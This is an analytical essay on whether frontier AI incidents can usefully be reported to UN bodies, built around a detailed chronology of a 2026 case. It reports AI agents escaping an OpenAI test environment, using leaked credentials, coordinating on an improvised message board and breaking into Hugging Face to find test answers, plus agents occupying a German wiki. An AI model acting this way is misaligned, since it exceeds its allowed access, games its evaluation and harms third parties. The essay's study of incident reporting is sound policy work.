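# Arguments that frontier AI incidents are poorly suited to UN-level reporting

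## What UN-level reporting of a frontier AI incident would mean

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them. A frontier AI incident is an event in which one of these models causes, or nearly causes, serious harm, or escapes its developer's control. Countries already tell one another about serious aviation accidents, nuclear power accidents and disease outbreaks through international arrangements. Frontier AI has no such arrangement with worldwide membership.

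Proposals for AI incident reporting at the United Nations go back at least to December 2023, when an advisory body to the Secretary-General published its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The report listed seven functions for international institutions, one of which was to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses. The matter became more pressing in 2026, after AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into computer systems outside the companies that built them. On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held what the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes as its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. At the meeting, a leading scientist and three company heads asked for better incident reporting.

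UN-level reporting means that states, or firms acting through states, send incident reports to a body open to every UN member. For example, a company in California would tell a US agency, the agency would tell the UN body, and the body would tell some or all of the other 192 members. The term does not cover a company's blog post, a notice sent only to a national regulator, a hotline between Washington and Beijing, or reporting among a group of allied governments. A sceptic can favour all of these and still think the UN is the wrong recipient.

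### What counts as an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the sealed environments of an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models, where they took about 17,600 actions over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The case clearly qualifies under either half of the definition, because the agents left their developer's control and broke into a third party's systems.

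Stanciuc notes that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported four cases in which its models reached real third-party systems during similar tests. These cases are harder to classify. Someone counting losses of control would include all four, because the models accessed computers outside the exercise. To count harm, they would first need to know what the models did on those systems and whether the owners lost anything. If a tester had left an internet connection open, some engineers would classify the event as a configuration mistake instead.

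The best-known working definition of an AI incident comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. It covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system has led to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. If harm could plausibly follow but has not yet done so, the OECD calls the event an AI hazard. This second category is broad. An entry in the OECD's public monitor, *Anthropic CEO Warns of Existential AI Risks and Imminent Superhuman Capabilities* (2026), classifies as a hazard a speech in New Delhi in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of catastrophic harm from poorly regulated AI at 10–25%. A model that came within one safeguard of escaping would also be classified as a hazard.

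The Royal Society's *The United Nations’ role in international AI governance* gives the most useful account of the difficulty of defining an AI incident. It summarises a workshop that the society held with the UN advisory body in February 2024, attended by people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Participants found it unclear what makes an incident specific to AI. A self-driving car crash could be a matter for transport investigators as much as for AI investigators. AI can also amplify harms that exist without it, such as cyberattacks and online misinformation. The UN's proposal also had not settled whether near misses would count.

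Together, these drafting problems amount to an objection. A duty to report needs a trigger. If each government sets its own, readers cannot compare countries by their totals, since two that each report ten incidents in a year may have had very different years. A low trigger would flood the receiving body with chatbot complaints, while a high one would exclude near misses, which offer lessons without serious harm. Agreeing on vocabulary would not solve the problem either. At a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, Syed Ahmed of the technology company Infosys described an attempt to map AI rules onto one another by machine. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, he found that "transparency" meant explainable models in an international standard and system logs in the European Union's AI Act. He concluded that a shared taxonomy would not be enough, and that the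 mapping had to go two or three levels down, to individual controls.

This problem is less serious than it was in 2024. The workshop was discussing AI of every kind, and restricting reports to frontier models excludes the self-driving car and most of the chatbot complaints. It would still be unclear whether near misses count, and when an attack that a person carried out with a model's help counts as an AI incident. Both questions would be difficult for any shared reporting system, even one between two countries, but at the UN many more governments would have to accept the answers.

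### Four uses for a report

A blunter complaint at the same workshop was that the purpose or outcome of reporting to the UN remained unclear. Reports can serve at least four purposes, each with very different requirements. No existing rule sets the entries in the table below, so they are inferred from what each purpose requires.

| Function | Who reports | To whom | How fast | In what detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
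| Early warning: a short notice that something has happened and may affect others | The developer or the victim, whichever notices first | Those who could be hit next: infrastructure operators, other developers, national cyber agencies | Hours to a few days | Little: what happened, which systems are exposed, what signs to look for |
| Shared learning: a fuller account of causes and remedies | The developer, ideally with the victim and outside investigators | Developers, testers and government safety institutes that could repeat the mistake | Weeks to months | Much: logs, failed safeguards, fixes that worked |
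| Trend assessment: a judgement, from many reports, of how often and how badly things go wrong | As many developers and states as possible | A body that counts and compares | Quarterly or yearly | Little per case, but in the same format every time |
| Accountability: the use of reports to establish fault and press for a remedy | The developer, and also someone with no stake in protecting it | A regulator, court or government with power to act | Months to years, with evidence kept from the first day | Much, including names and proof |

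A reporting system built for one of these purposes can serve another badly. Where commercial sensitivity would deter firms from reporting, the Royal Society workshop suggested tools that collate information anonymously, modelled on channels for reporting software flaws. Anonymity helps with learning and probably with tracking trends, but it rules out accountability, which depends on knowing whose model was involved. A system built for accountability can in turn hinder learning, because a company that expects its report to be used in a lawsuit will let its lawyers write it, and engineers elsewhere will learn little from it.

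The functions also differ in how much they depend on coverage, meaning the share of serious incidents that a system receives. A single early warning is useful even if nine other incidents go unreported, because somebody can still patch a server. Trend assessment needs much fuller coverage, because the count is misleading if the missing cases differ from the reported ones, as cases that firms or states would rather hide surely do. Shared learning depends on coverage more than early warning does, but less than trend assessment. The usual model for it is aviation, where airlines log minor failures and near misses so that the whole industry can learn from them. SecurityBrief Asia carried this comparison in its coverage of the debate on AI safety.

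The country that reports an incident need not be the one where the developer is based. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on the day of the Council meeting that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. Which country reports hardly matters for early warning, but it matters a great deal for accountability, because the affected country's government has an interest in a remedy but no authority over the foreign company.

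### What the UN has now

Two UN bodies deal with AI governance as a whole, and neither receives incident reports. General Assembly resolution 79/325 created both in August 2025.

The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. Under the resolution, they are to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, in a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it and in shorter thematic briefs. Their remit covers only non-military AI. The Panel cannot demand a company's logs, inspect a laboratory or call a witness. It can still write about incidents, and it published a brief on the July break-in at Hugging Face as the General Assembly opened in September 2026. But nobody was required to give it information, so it could work only from what others had chosen to disclose.

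The second is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, described its opening event in September 2025 as part of a wider UN effort to assess the technology and consider possible limits on its use. The first full session ran for two days in Geneva in July 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), it led to an 18-page summary by the two co-chairs, dated 8 September, and a second session in New York on 3–4 May 2027. The co-chairs of that session are to work towards "common understandings" on priority areas. The paper supports the process but acknowledges that universal membership, which gives the Dialogue its legitimacy, also makes it hard to agree on more than the lowest common denominator.

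UN officials describe the Dialogue as a facilitator rather than a future regulator. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy for digital technologies, told the Geneva session that it was "not a top-down platform" and called its work horizontal facilitation. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, said the Panel provides the evidence and the Dialogue provides the direction. Under that division, neither body is responsible for taking reports when an AI agent escapes control.

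In 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres warned the Security Council about the grave risks of unregulated AI, as Mishra (2025) reported in *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* records another informal discussion there on 2 September 2026. Unlike the Panel and the Dialogue, the Council can bind every UN member, so in principle it could impose a duty to report. But it has only fifteen members, and five of them hold a veto, including the United States, which used the September meeting to reject new global governance structures. No state or company currently has a duty to report a frontier AI incident to any part of the UN.

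### What the proponents have asked for

All four people who briefed the Council on 23 September spoke about incidents. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the most complete account of what they asked for.

Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism. By putting the definition first, he conceded the Royal Society workshop's point. The two together are best suited to assessing trends, the use of reports that most depends on everyone counting incidents the same way.

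Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted accurate and rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents. He also wanted secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share emerging vulnerabilities and threats. His proposal describes early warning for a chosen set of recipients. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the same participants for these channels, and *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Altman asked for private channels as well as governmental ones.

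Amodei proposed something narrower, a notification system for AI incidents "significant to global security" that would accompany common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. The threshold would keep the number of notices small, but someone would have to decide under pressure, probably within hours, whether an event had crossed it.

Clément Delangue spoke as the head of Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in. He asked for stronger global standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, and suggested that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step logs of what an agent did. None of the other three asked for anything so detailed. Engineers would want these traces to learn from one another's incidents, but investigators could use them equally well to assign blame.

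In Xinhua's account, none of the four named the UN as the recipient of the reports. They made their requests in a UN chamber, and ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) says that Altman and Amodei wanted countries to set safeguards through the Security Council. But countries could agree on safeguards there without having incident reports sent to the UN.

Since the summer, Altman's other statements have favoured arrangements outside the UN. In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, he had proposed a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which belongs to the wider UN system (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). By July he was asking in the *Financial Times* for "a US-led international forum" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). In September OpenAI asked the US Congress for national incident-reporting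 rules (The Star, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). Two days before the Council met, the company published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which has one section on common incident reporting protocols and another titled "The United States should lead". Ruberry's *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (2026) interprets the proposal as a call for such a coalition. Amodei also seems to have a smaller group in mind, judging by the Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a critique of his recent essay on regulation.

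Among the governments at the meeting, France came closest to naming the UN. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write common rules within the UN framework and to strengthen safeguards and oversight (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). A reporting duty would fit naturally within that framework, although the account does not mention one. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, also wanted a single set of global standards, but planned to pursue them through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain leads in 2027.

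The proposal most closely tied to a UN process came from Costa Rica's representative, who co-chaired the Geneva session on safe and trustworthy AI on 7 July 2026. At that session she proposed "minimal viable interoperability", under which countries would advance shared terminology, comparable risk classifications, consistent documentation, interoperable incident reporting and ways of evaluating models in many languages before the 2027 Dialogue. Each country would keep its own reporting system, but the systems would become similar enough for a report written in one to make sense in another. Countries would settle the format and the deadline at the UN, but she did not ask for the UN to receive the reports.

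She wanted to involve the UN because of who gets left out, citing 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, that take no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance. She also noted that in 2025 institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. The exclusion of so many countries is an argument for a universal body, but reporting to such a body would be fragile. The United States and China account for 94 of those 107 models, and either government could leave a large gap in the record by not taking part.

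### The sceptical argument

Put as briefly as possible, the case against UN-level reporting runs as follows.

1. UN processes move too slowly for incident reports to reach the people who need them in time.
2. Private firms hold the facts about frontier AI incidents, and states, which are the UN's members, cannot pass on what they do not know.
3. The details that make a report useful to defenders also help attackers, and a body open to every state cannot keep them from spreading.
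4. States would decide what to report, and how to use the reports of others, by political advantage, and the United States, home to several of the leading developers, opposes the whole enterprise.

Therefore a UN-level system would receive few reports, late and thin in content, and would do little that another channel could not do better.

Each premise is a separate reason for the conclusion, so a defender of UN-level reporting who shows that the UN can move quickly still has to deal with governments that will not report anything. The premises also matter more for some of the four functions than for others. Slowness would make early warning nearly useless but would barely affect a yearly count of incidents. The risk of leaked details also barely applies to that count, which contains no details.

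It is hard to find anyone who defends all four premises together. The argument mostly combines points from critics who each argue for one premise, often against UN governance of AI in general. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, raised the problem of speed when discussing the Security Council's September 2025 debate on AI, peace and security. It said that many of the UN's deliberative processes date from an era of telegrams. A criticism of deliberation does not automatically apply to a duty officer who forwards a notice. The Royal Society note contains a version of the second premise, that nobody has to share information to sell AI, whereas airlines must do so to fly internationally. This point appears in a passage about forecasting the technology's future, not the one about incidents.

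The best support for the third premise comes from a proponent, Altman. His request for secure channels among governments, operators and experts makes sense only if some of the information shared there should not reach everybody, and it is in tension with Delangue's request for full traces. The fourth premise draws on speeches about who should control AI in general. Russia's deputy ambassador told the Council that states should decide on controls at the national level and that dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against cliques that force other countries to take sides. Neither remark, as reported, was about incident reports, and a government could hold either view and still send the UN a two-line notice that an agent had escaped.

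## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026: who knew what, and when

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack computer systems: GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month, and a research prototype that it never meant to release. It ran the test with its usual safeguards switched off and without direct internet access. Nobody told the agents to break into Hugging Face; they did it because they guessed that the answers to the test might be there. About 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had improvised, and 700 joined the attack, according to the local news site Mission Local.

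Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. Hugging Face, the victim, gave its first account in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, reports the September discovery. The last four columns show what each party could have reported at the time and, where it matters, what it did not yet know. These entries are inferences from the published record.

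| Date | Event | OpenAI | Hugging Face | US government | UN bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training leave one another notes on an internal server and reach the internet without permission | Misbehaving agents, which one team saw in late May. Unaware of the extent | Nothing. Unaware that agents were using its users' leaked credentials | Nothing | Nothing |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a cyber test and let the test run | Agents probing its network. Unaware that they had gained administrator rights the day before | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
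| 4–5 July | Agent activity crashes the server; staff find an administrator-level compromise | A serious internal breach. Leaders unaware of what the agents' messages meant | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects and stops them | Nothing. Unaware of the break-in | From about 13 July, an intrusion. Unaware of whose agents | Nothing until Hugging Face reported it | Nothing |
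| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its first notice | Nothing. Unaware of its own role | An AI-driven intrusion. Unaware of the model or developer | The intrusion. No sign that it knew the developer | The public notice only |
| 19–20 July | An alert starts an investigation; a day later OpenAI makes the link to Hugging Face | From 20 July, its own responsibility. Unaware of all the services affected | From 20 July, the developer's name | No sign that it knew the developer | The public notice only |
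| 21 July | OpenAI publishes a statement | The cause, in outline. Still reconstructing the earlier months | Its side of the break-in, in detail by 27 July | The cause, by 23 July at the latest | The public statement only |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | A chronology back to April, without all of the May probing | Nothing new | The public record | Causes and lessons, without the logs |
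| 17 September | Reuters reports that agents had probed Hugging Face from 13 May | The probing, after an outside researcher found it | The probing, after OpenAI notified it | The public record | The public record |
| September, as the General Assembly opened | The Scientific Panel publishes a brief on AI agents and misalignment | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new | An expert reading of the public record |
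| 23 September | The Security Council meets on AI safety | Altman speaks in person | Delangue speaks in person and asks for shared agent records | Its own findings, if it had any | Testimony from both companies |

### Signs inside OpenAI before the break-in

The earliest trace is a file that an agent wrote to an internal software server on 20 April. On 12 May another agent left a note there asking for a file missing from its task, and by 26 May agents were using the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access around that time. But OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or grasp what it meant.

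On 27 June OpenAI staff nearly caught the problem. They followed up an alert and saw that agents in the cyber test were using the server as a message board, but the on-call team advised them that the test need not stop. A week later the server crashed. Staff took it offline on 5 July and told JFrog, the software's maker, about the flaw on 6 July. They restarted the tests on 7 July, while delegates to the Global Dialogue in Geneva were discussing safe and trustworthy AI. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

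As far as the record shows, JFrog was the only outside party that heard anything before the break-in, and it heard only about a software flaw. A reporting system that covered near misses would have had its best chance to help on 5 July, six days before the agents entered Hugging Face. But the notice would have described a contained failure on one company's server, giving Hugging Face little reason to think it was next. A duty to report might have helped indirectly, because whoever had to write the notice might have asked around and found the team that had seen the message board in May. This is a guess, although OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

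### How OpenAI found out

When Hugging Face issued its notice on 16 July, it did not know whose agents it had fought off. It supposed that a hostile outsider had used either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an openly available model without any. Even if Hugging Face had reported honestly to a UN body that day, the body would have recorded the case as a cyberattack by an unknown party.

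OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged odd activity on its research systems, where agents were still at work. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected, and on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the intruder had used them. OpenAI learned from this reply that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

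Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server, and a message passing it to OpenAI may have been the most useful one that nobody sent. OpenAI has not said when the investigators found the name. If they had it by 17 July, when the two companies were already in touch, passing it on could have stopped the agents about two days sooner, before they took over one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July.

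In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is accurate for the alert of 19 July, but the statement did not mention that the alert came more than a week after the break-in, or that staff had seen warning signs in May and June. On 28 July the company added that agents had used four accounts on four other services. A UN body that relied on the first statement would have had to make several corrections.

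### What governments knew

At least one law enforcement agency heard about the break-in before OpenAI understood its own part in it. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had already reported the incident to law enforcement. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) cites one person familiar with the matter who named the FBI. The FBI declined to comment, and OpenAI alleged "several inaccuracies" in the story without specifying any. Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the date of the call to the FBI was still unclear at the end of July.

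The White House knew about the incident by 23 July, when an official confirmed that Michael Kratsios, the president's top technology adviser, had been briefed, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). Whether OpenAI told any government before it told the public is unknown. Its technical report describes dealings with Hugging Face, JFrog, a security firm and outside reviewers, but does not mention notifying any government.

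Other officials relied mostly on public information. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) cited press reports and OpenAI's blog post in their 31 July letter to Altman. A California emergency official told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report under state law, according to Mission Local. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, did not open an inquiry until September, Kapko (2026) reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*.

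A report to the UN would have gone through the US government. Before 21 July, the government could have reported at most an intrusion from an unknown source. After that, it could have sent the UN a short notice at any time, but most of the information it could have included was already on OpenAI's website.

### The intervals

| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in to detection by the victim | 11 July, 04:38 UTC | about 13 July | about 2 days |
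| Break-in to detection by the developer | 11 July, 04:38 UTC | 19 July, 12:03 UTC | 8 days, 7 hours |
| Detection by the developer to attribution | 19 July, 12:03 UTC | 20 July | about a day |
| Attribution to publication | 20 July | 21 July | about a day |
| Publication to full technical report | 21 July | 26 August | 36 days |
| Publication to the Scientific Panel's brief | 21 July | September, as the General Assembly opened | roughly 7–9 weeks |
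| Publication to the Security Council meeting | 21 July | 23 September | 64 days |

The time at which Hugging Face detected the intrusion is an estimate. The company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had caught the intruder "earlier this week", and the intrusion ended on Monday 13 July.

OpenAI made its public statement ten days after the break-in, and for more than eight of those days it had not noticed anything. A faster channel to the UN, or to anyone else, could have saved only part of the remaining time. But this conclusion depends on counting from the break-in. An OpenAI team had seen agents on the internet in late May, and the company took about eight weeks from then to understand what its agents were doing. An outside body asking questions might have shortened that period.

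Better monitoring could shorten the eight days. OpenAI estimates that its current system, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made that estimate in hindsight, after studying the attack closely.

The 64 days show how long the Council took to discuss the matter in a formal meeting. They do not measure how fast a UN reporting system would work, because nobody had asked any part of the UN to receive a report in July. Even so, the UN first used the information far too late for early warning. When OpenAI published its statement, the intruders had been out of Hugging Face's systems for eight days, and OpenAI was contacting the owners of the other affected services itself.

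### How the information reached the UN

The Scientific Panel's brief was meant for shared learning, and a two-month delay is tolerable for that purpose. By September the experts had far more to draw on than a government notice would have contained in July. Hugging Face had published a technical timeline on 27 July. OpenAI's report and an independent study of the agents' behaviour by METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit research groups, followed on 26 August. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a July paper by the legal scholars Arnold and Llerena (2026), had listed what outsiders still needed to know, including how OpenAI detected the breach, how long detection took and whether similar incidents had happened before. OpenAI's report answered these three questions.

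The public record still had gaps. OpenAI's report covered one part of the May activity, the use of a stolen credential to look for a biology file. In September the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found that agents had also taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent unusual files to the company's servers, apparently to look for weaknesses. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI found evidence that this probing was part of the July break-in.

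An intergovernmental record of the break-in, from outside the UN, has a much earlier date. The entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is dated 21 July, the day of OpenAI's statement. According to its machine-written summary, the agents stole no customer data. But OpenAI wrote in its August report that they had downloaded a private file from a Hugging Face user's account. An international body can log an incident quickly if it works from public statements, but its record will carry over any errors or omissions in them.

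### How far one case can be taken

The chronology is unusually detailed because both companies chose to publish, but much of it depends on OpenAI's own account. CrowdStrike, a security firm OpenAI retained, helped validate key findings. The independent reviewers had a narrower task. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI set the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July, and Redwood Research listed the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation as out of scope. No outsider has therefore confirmed what OpenAI's staff saw in May, or why the on-call team let the test continue in June. Hugging Face's account does support the dates on which the two companies compared evidence.

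The one-day gap between attribution and publication is probably much shorter than usual. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and knew by 20 July who was responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long. OpenAI was slower when no victim had spoken up. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, and its leadership knew for weeks before confirming the incident on 5 September. Outside researchers had found the posts. In another case, involving the software repository RubyGems, OpenAI employees realised their AI was responsible only after an outside safety group had found the activity, two people told Reuters.

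Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim, with its own AI tools for spotting intruders and a security team that could reconstruct an attack within hours. A small hospital might have noticed nothing. The July case shows that a leading developer can go more than a week without noticing what its agents have done, and that a victim can report promptly without knowing what kind of incident it has suffered. The case is not reliable evidence of how often either happens, and it cannot show how OpenAI would have behaved if the first notice had gone to a government in confidence instead of onto a public blog.

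## The argument that intergovernmental processes are too slow

An intergovernmental process can be too slow for incident reporting in three ways. Governments may take too long to create a reporting system, they may take too long to revise its definitions and thresholds as the technology changes, or a working system may take too long to pass on a single report. A process that is slow in one of these ways may not be slow in the others. For example, a treaty that took ten years to negotiate can still require an official to send a notice within 24 hours. The Security Council took 64 days to hold a formal meeting after OpenAI's July statement, but this is weaker evidence that the UN is too slow for incident reporting than it appears.

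After the Council's September 2025 debate, the Stimson Center argued that AI evolves faster than diplomatic consensus can form. One process it mentions, a UN expert group in Geneva, had worked on autonomous weapons for over a decade, and the Secretary-General was still calling for a ban at the debate. The argument is strongest when applied to creating and revising rules, because governments need consensus for both.

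### Creating a reporting system

The Scientific Panel is the best recent measure of how long the UN takes to set up an AI body. Governments promised it in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that they adopted in September 2024. They established it in August 2025 after intergovernmental negotiations (Onmanorama, 2026). The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

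| Step at the UN | Date | Time since previous step | Some models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | – | – |
| Resolution 79/325 | August 2025 | 11 months | Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 |
| Panel's first meeting | March 2026 | 6 months | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
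| Preliminary report | July 2026 | 4 months | GPT-5.4, Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Mythos 5 |

The Panel published a preliminary report 21 months after governments promised to create it, and in that time OpenAI alone released at least seven numbered GPT models. The comparison is a little unfair to the UN, because governments only have to create the Panel once. But they would have to create an incident reporting system from scratch, since neither the Panel nor the Global Dialogue has a mandate to receive incident reports. If governments promised such a system at the Dialogue's session in May 2027 and moved at the same pace, it would produce its first output around February 2029.

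Even that may be optimistic. Tony Oweke, who has represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the Panel was run, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution that did not specify how the Panel would get its rules of procedure. The Panel's forty experts can settle their procedures afterwards, but a reporting duty has to be more specific, because a ministry or company must know what to report, to whom and by when.

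Governments have sometimes moved much faster. After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for nearly three days, by which time workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*, governments adopted the convention in Vienna on 26 September, five months after the accident, and it entered into force a month later. It now has 136 parties, including four international organisations.

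The negotiators had several advantages. They could build on guidelines for reporting cross-border releases that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had published in 1985. The treaty needed the consent of only three states to take effect, and others could join later. Its obligations were also light, since governments had to report accidents but could keep their reactors. The autonomous weapons talks are harder because they concern what armies may own and use.

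An AI reporting duty, like the nuclear one, would ask little of governments. Costa Rica's proposal for interoperable incident reporting could also serve the same purpose as the 1985 guidelines, if countries agreed on a common format before trying to negotiate a treaty. But the political conditions are less favourable. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for a notification system within weeks of his country's accident, whereas the United States responded to the 2026 incidents by rejecting new global structures. The UN can create a reporting system quickly, but only when the governments that matter most want one.

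### Revising definitions and thresholds

Definitions of an AI incident quickly become outdated. At the Royal Society's workshop in February 2024, participants wondered how to classify self-driving car crashes and misinformation. By the summer of 2026, the urgent cases involved agents that had broken into other organisations' computers. If governments had agreed on a detailed list of reportable events in 2024, they might already have needed to renegotiate it.

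Public health rules have been similarly slow to change. Under the International Health Regulations, countries report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). From 1981 the regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not require countries to report AIDS, or Ebola when it broke out in Zaire in 1995. WHO members called for a revision that year and adopted one in 2005, and it took effect in 2007. A definition of reportable AI incidents that took twelve years to update would be useless for most of that time.

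The revision itself contained a good solution. It kept a short list of diseases that countries must always report, but for everything else it set four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the WHO of a health event if the answer to any two of four questions about it is yes. The questions applied to COVID-19 without amendment, even though governments wrote them before the disease existed.

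A treaty on AI incidents could likewise describe events instead of listing models or capabilities. The criteria could be whether a model acted outside its developer's control, whether it reached systems that belonged to someone else, and whether the same failure could happen at another developer. The July break-in would have met all three, and none depends on a benchmark score or an amount of computing power that next year's models will exceed. Governments would still disagree about borderline cases, but that is a problem of consistency more than of speed.

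Some details would still need regular updating, such as the format of a report or the list of systems that count as critical. Governments can speed this up by leaving it to experts, though this has drawbacks. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose member governments help choose its questions and approve its summaries, takes six to seven years to complete each cycle of reports. The Scientific Panel is more independent of governments and reports every year, but its thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. Less scrutiny seems acceptable for designing a reporting form, but less so for deciding which companies have a legal duty to report.

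### How quickly a report goes stale

A report might also arrive after everyone has stopped using the model it describes. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes a related "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to make important decisions but may get it too late to decide. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) summarised the point slightly differently, saying that the technology has moved on by the time the evidence arrives. These problems are separate, because a warning can come too late to prevent damage while the model is still in use, and a report on a retired model can still inform a decision yet to be made.

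The Panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". One of its remedies is to keep measuring how AI systems behave after release, partly through incident reporting. So the dilemma is also a reason to start collecting reports early.

If a model stays in service for *m* months and an incident happens soon after its release, a report that reaches its readers *t* months later is useful for a fraction 1 − *t*/*m* of the model's service life. If *t* is at least *m*, the fraction is zero.

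The value of *m* depends on what "in service" means. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the retirement dates of the company's models, and the dates in the model names show roughly when each came out. Claude Sonnet 3.7 lasted 12 months, Sonnet 4 lasted 13, and Haiku 3.5 lasted 16. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from outside developers after less than five months, but kept it available to some ChatGPT subscribers for 16 months. A model stays the newest in its line for much less time. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI released a new general-purpose model about every two months.

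| Delay before the report arrives (*t*) | Useful fraction if *m* = 12 months (in service) | Useful fraction if *m* = 2 months (newest model) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 99.7% | 98% |
| 36 days (OpenAI's full report after its first statement) | 90% | 40% |
| 2 months (roughly, the Panel's brief) | 83% | 0% |
| 6 months | 50% | 0% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% |

By this measure, a notice sent within a day loses almost no time, and a yearly report arrives too late under either definition. Whether a delay of a month or two is too long depends on who needs the report. A hospital that runs a model is exposed to its faults until it switches to another, so the 12-month figure applies. The two-month figure applies to a government that wants to know what the most capable model might do next week. The table also understates the effect of delay, because it assumes that the incident happens at the start of the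 period. If an incident happens six months into a year of service, a two-month delay uses up a third of the remaining time.

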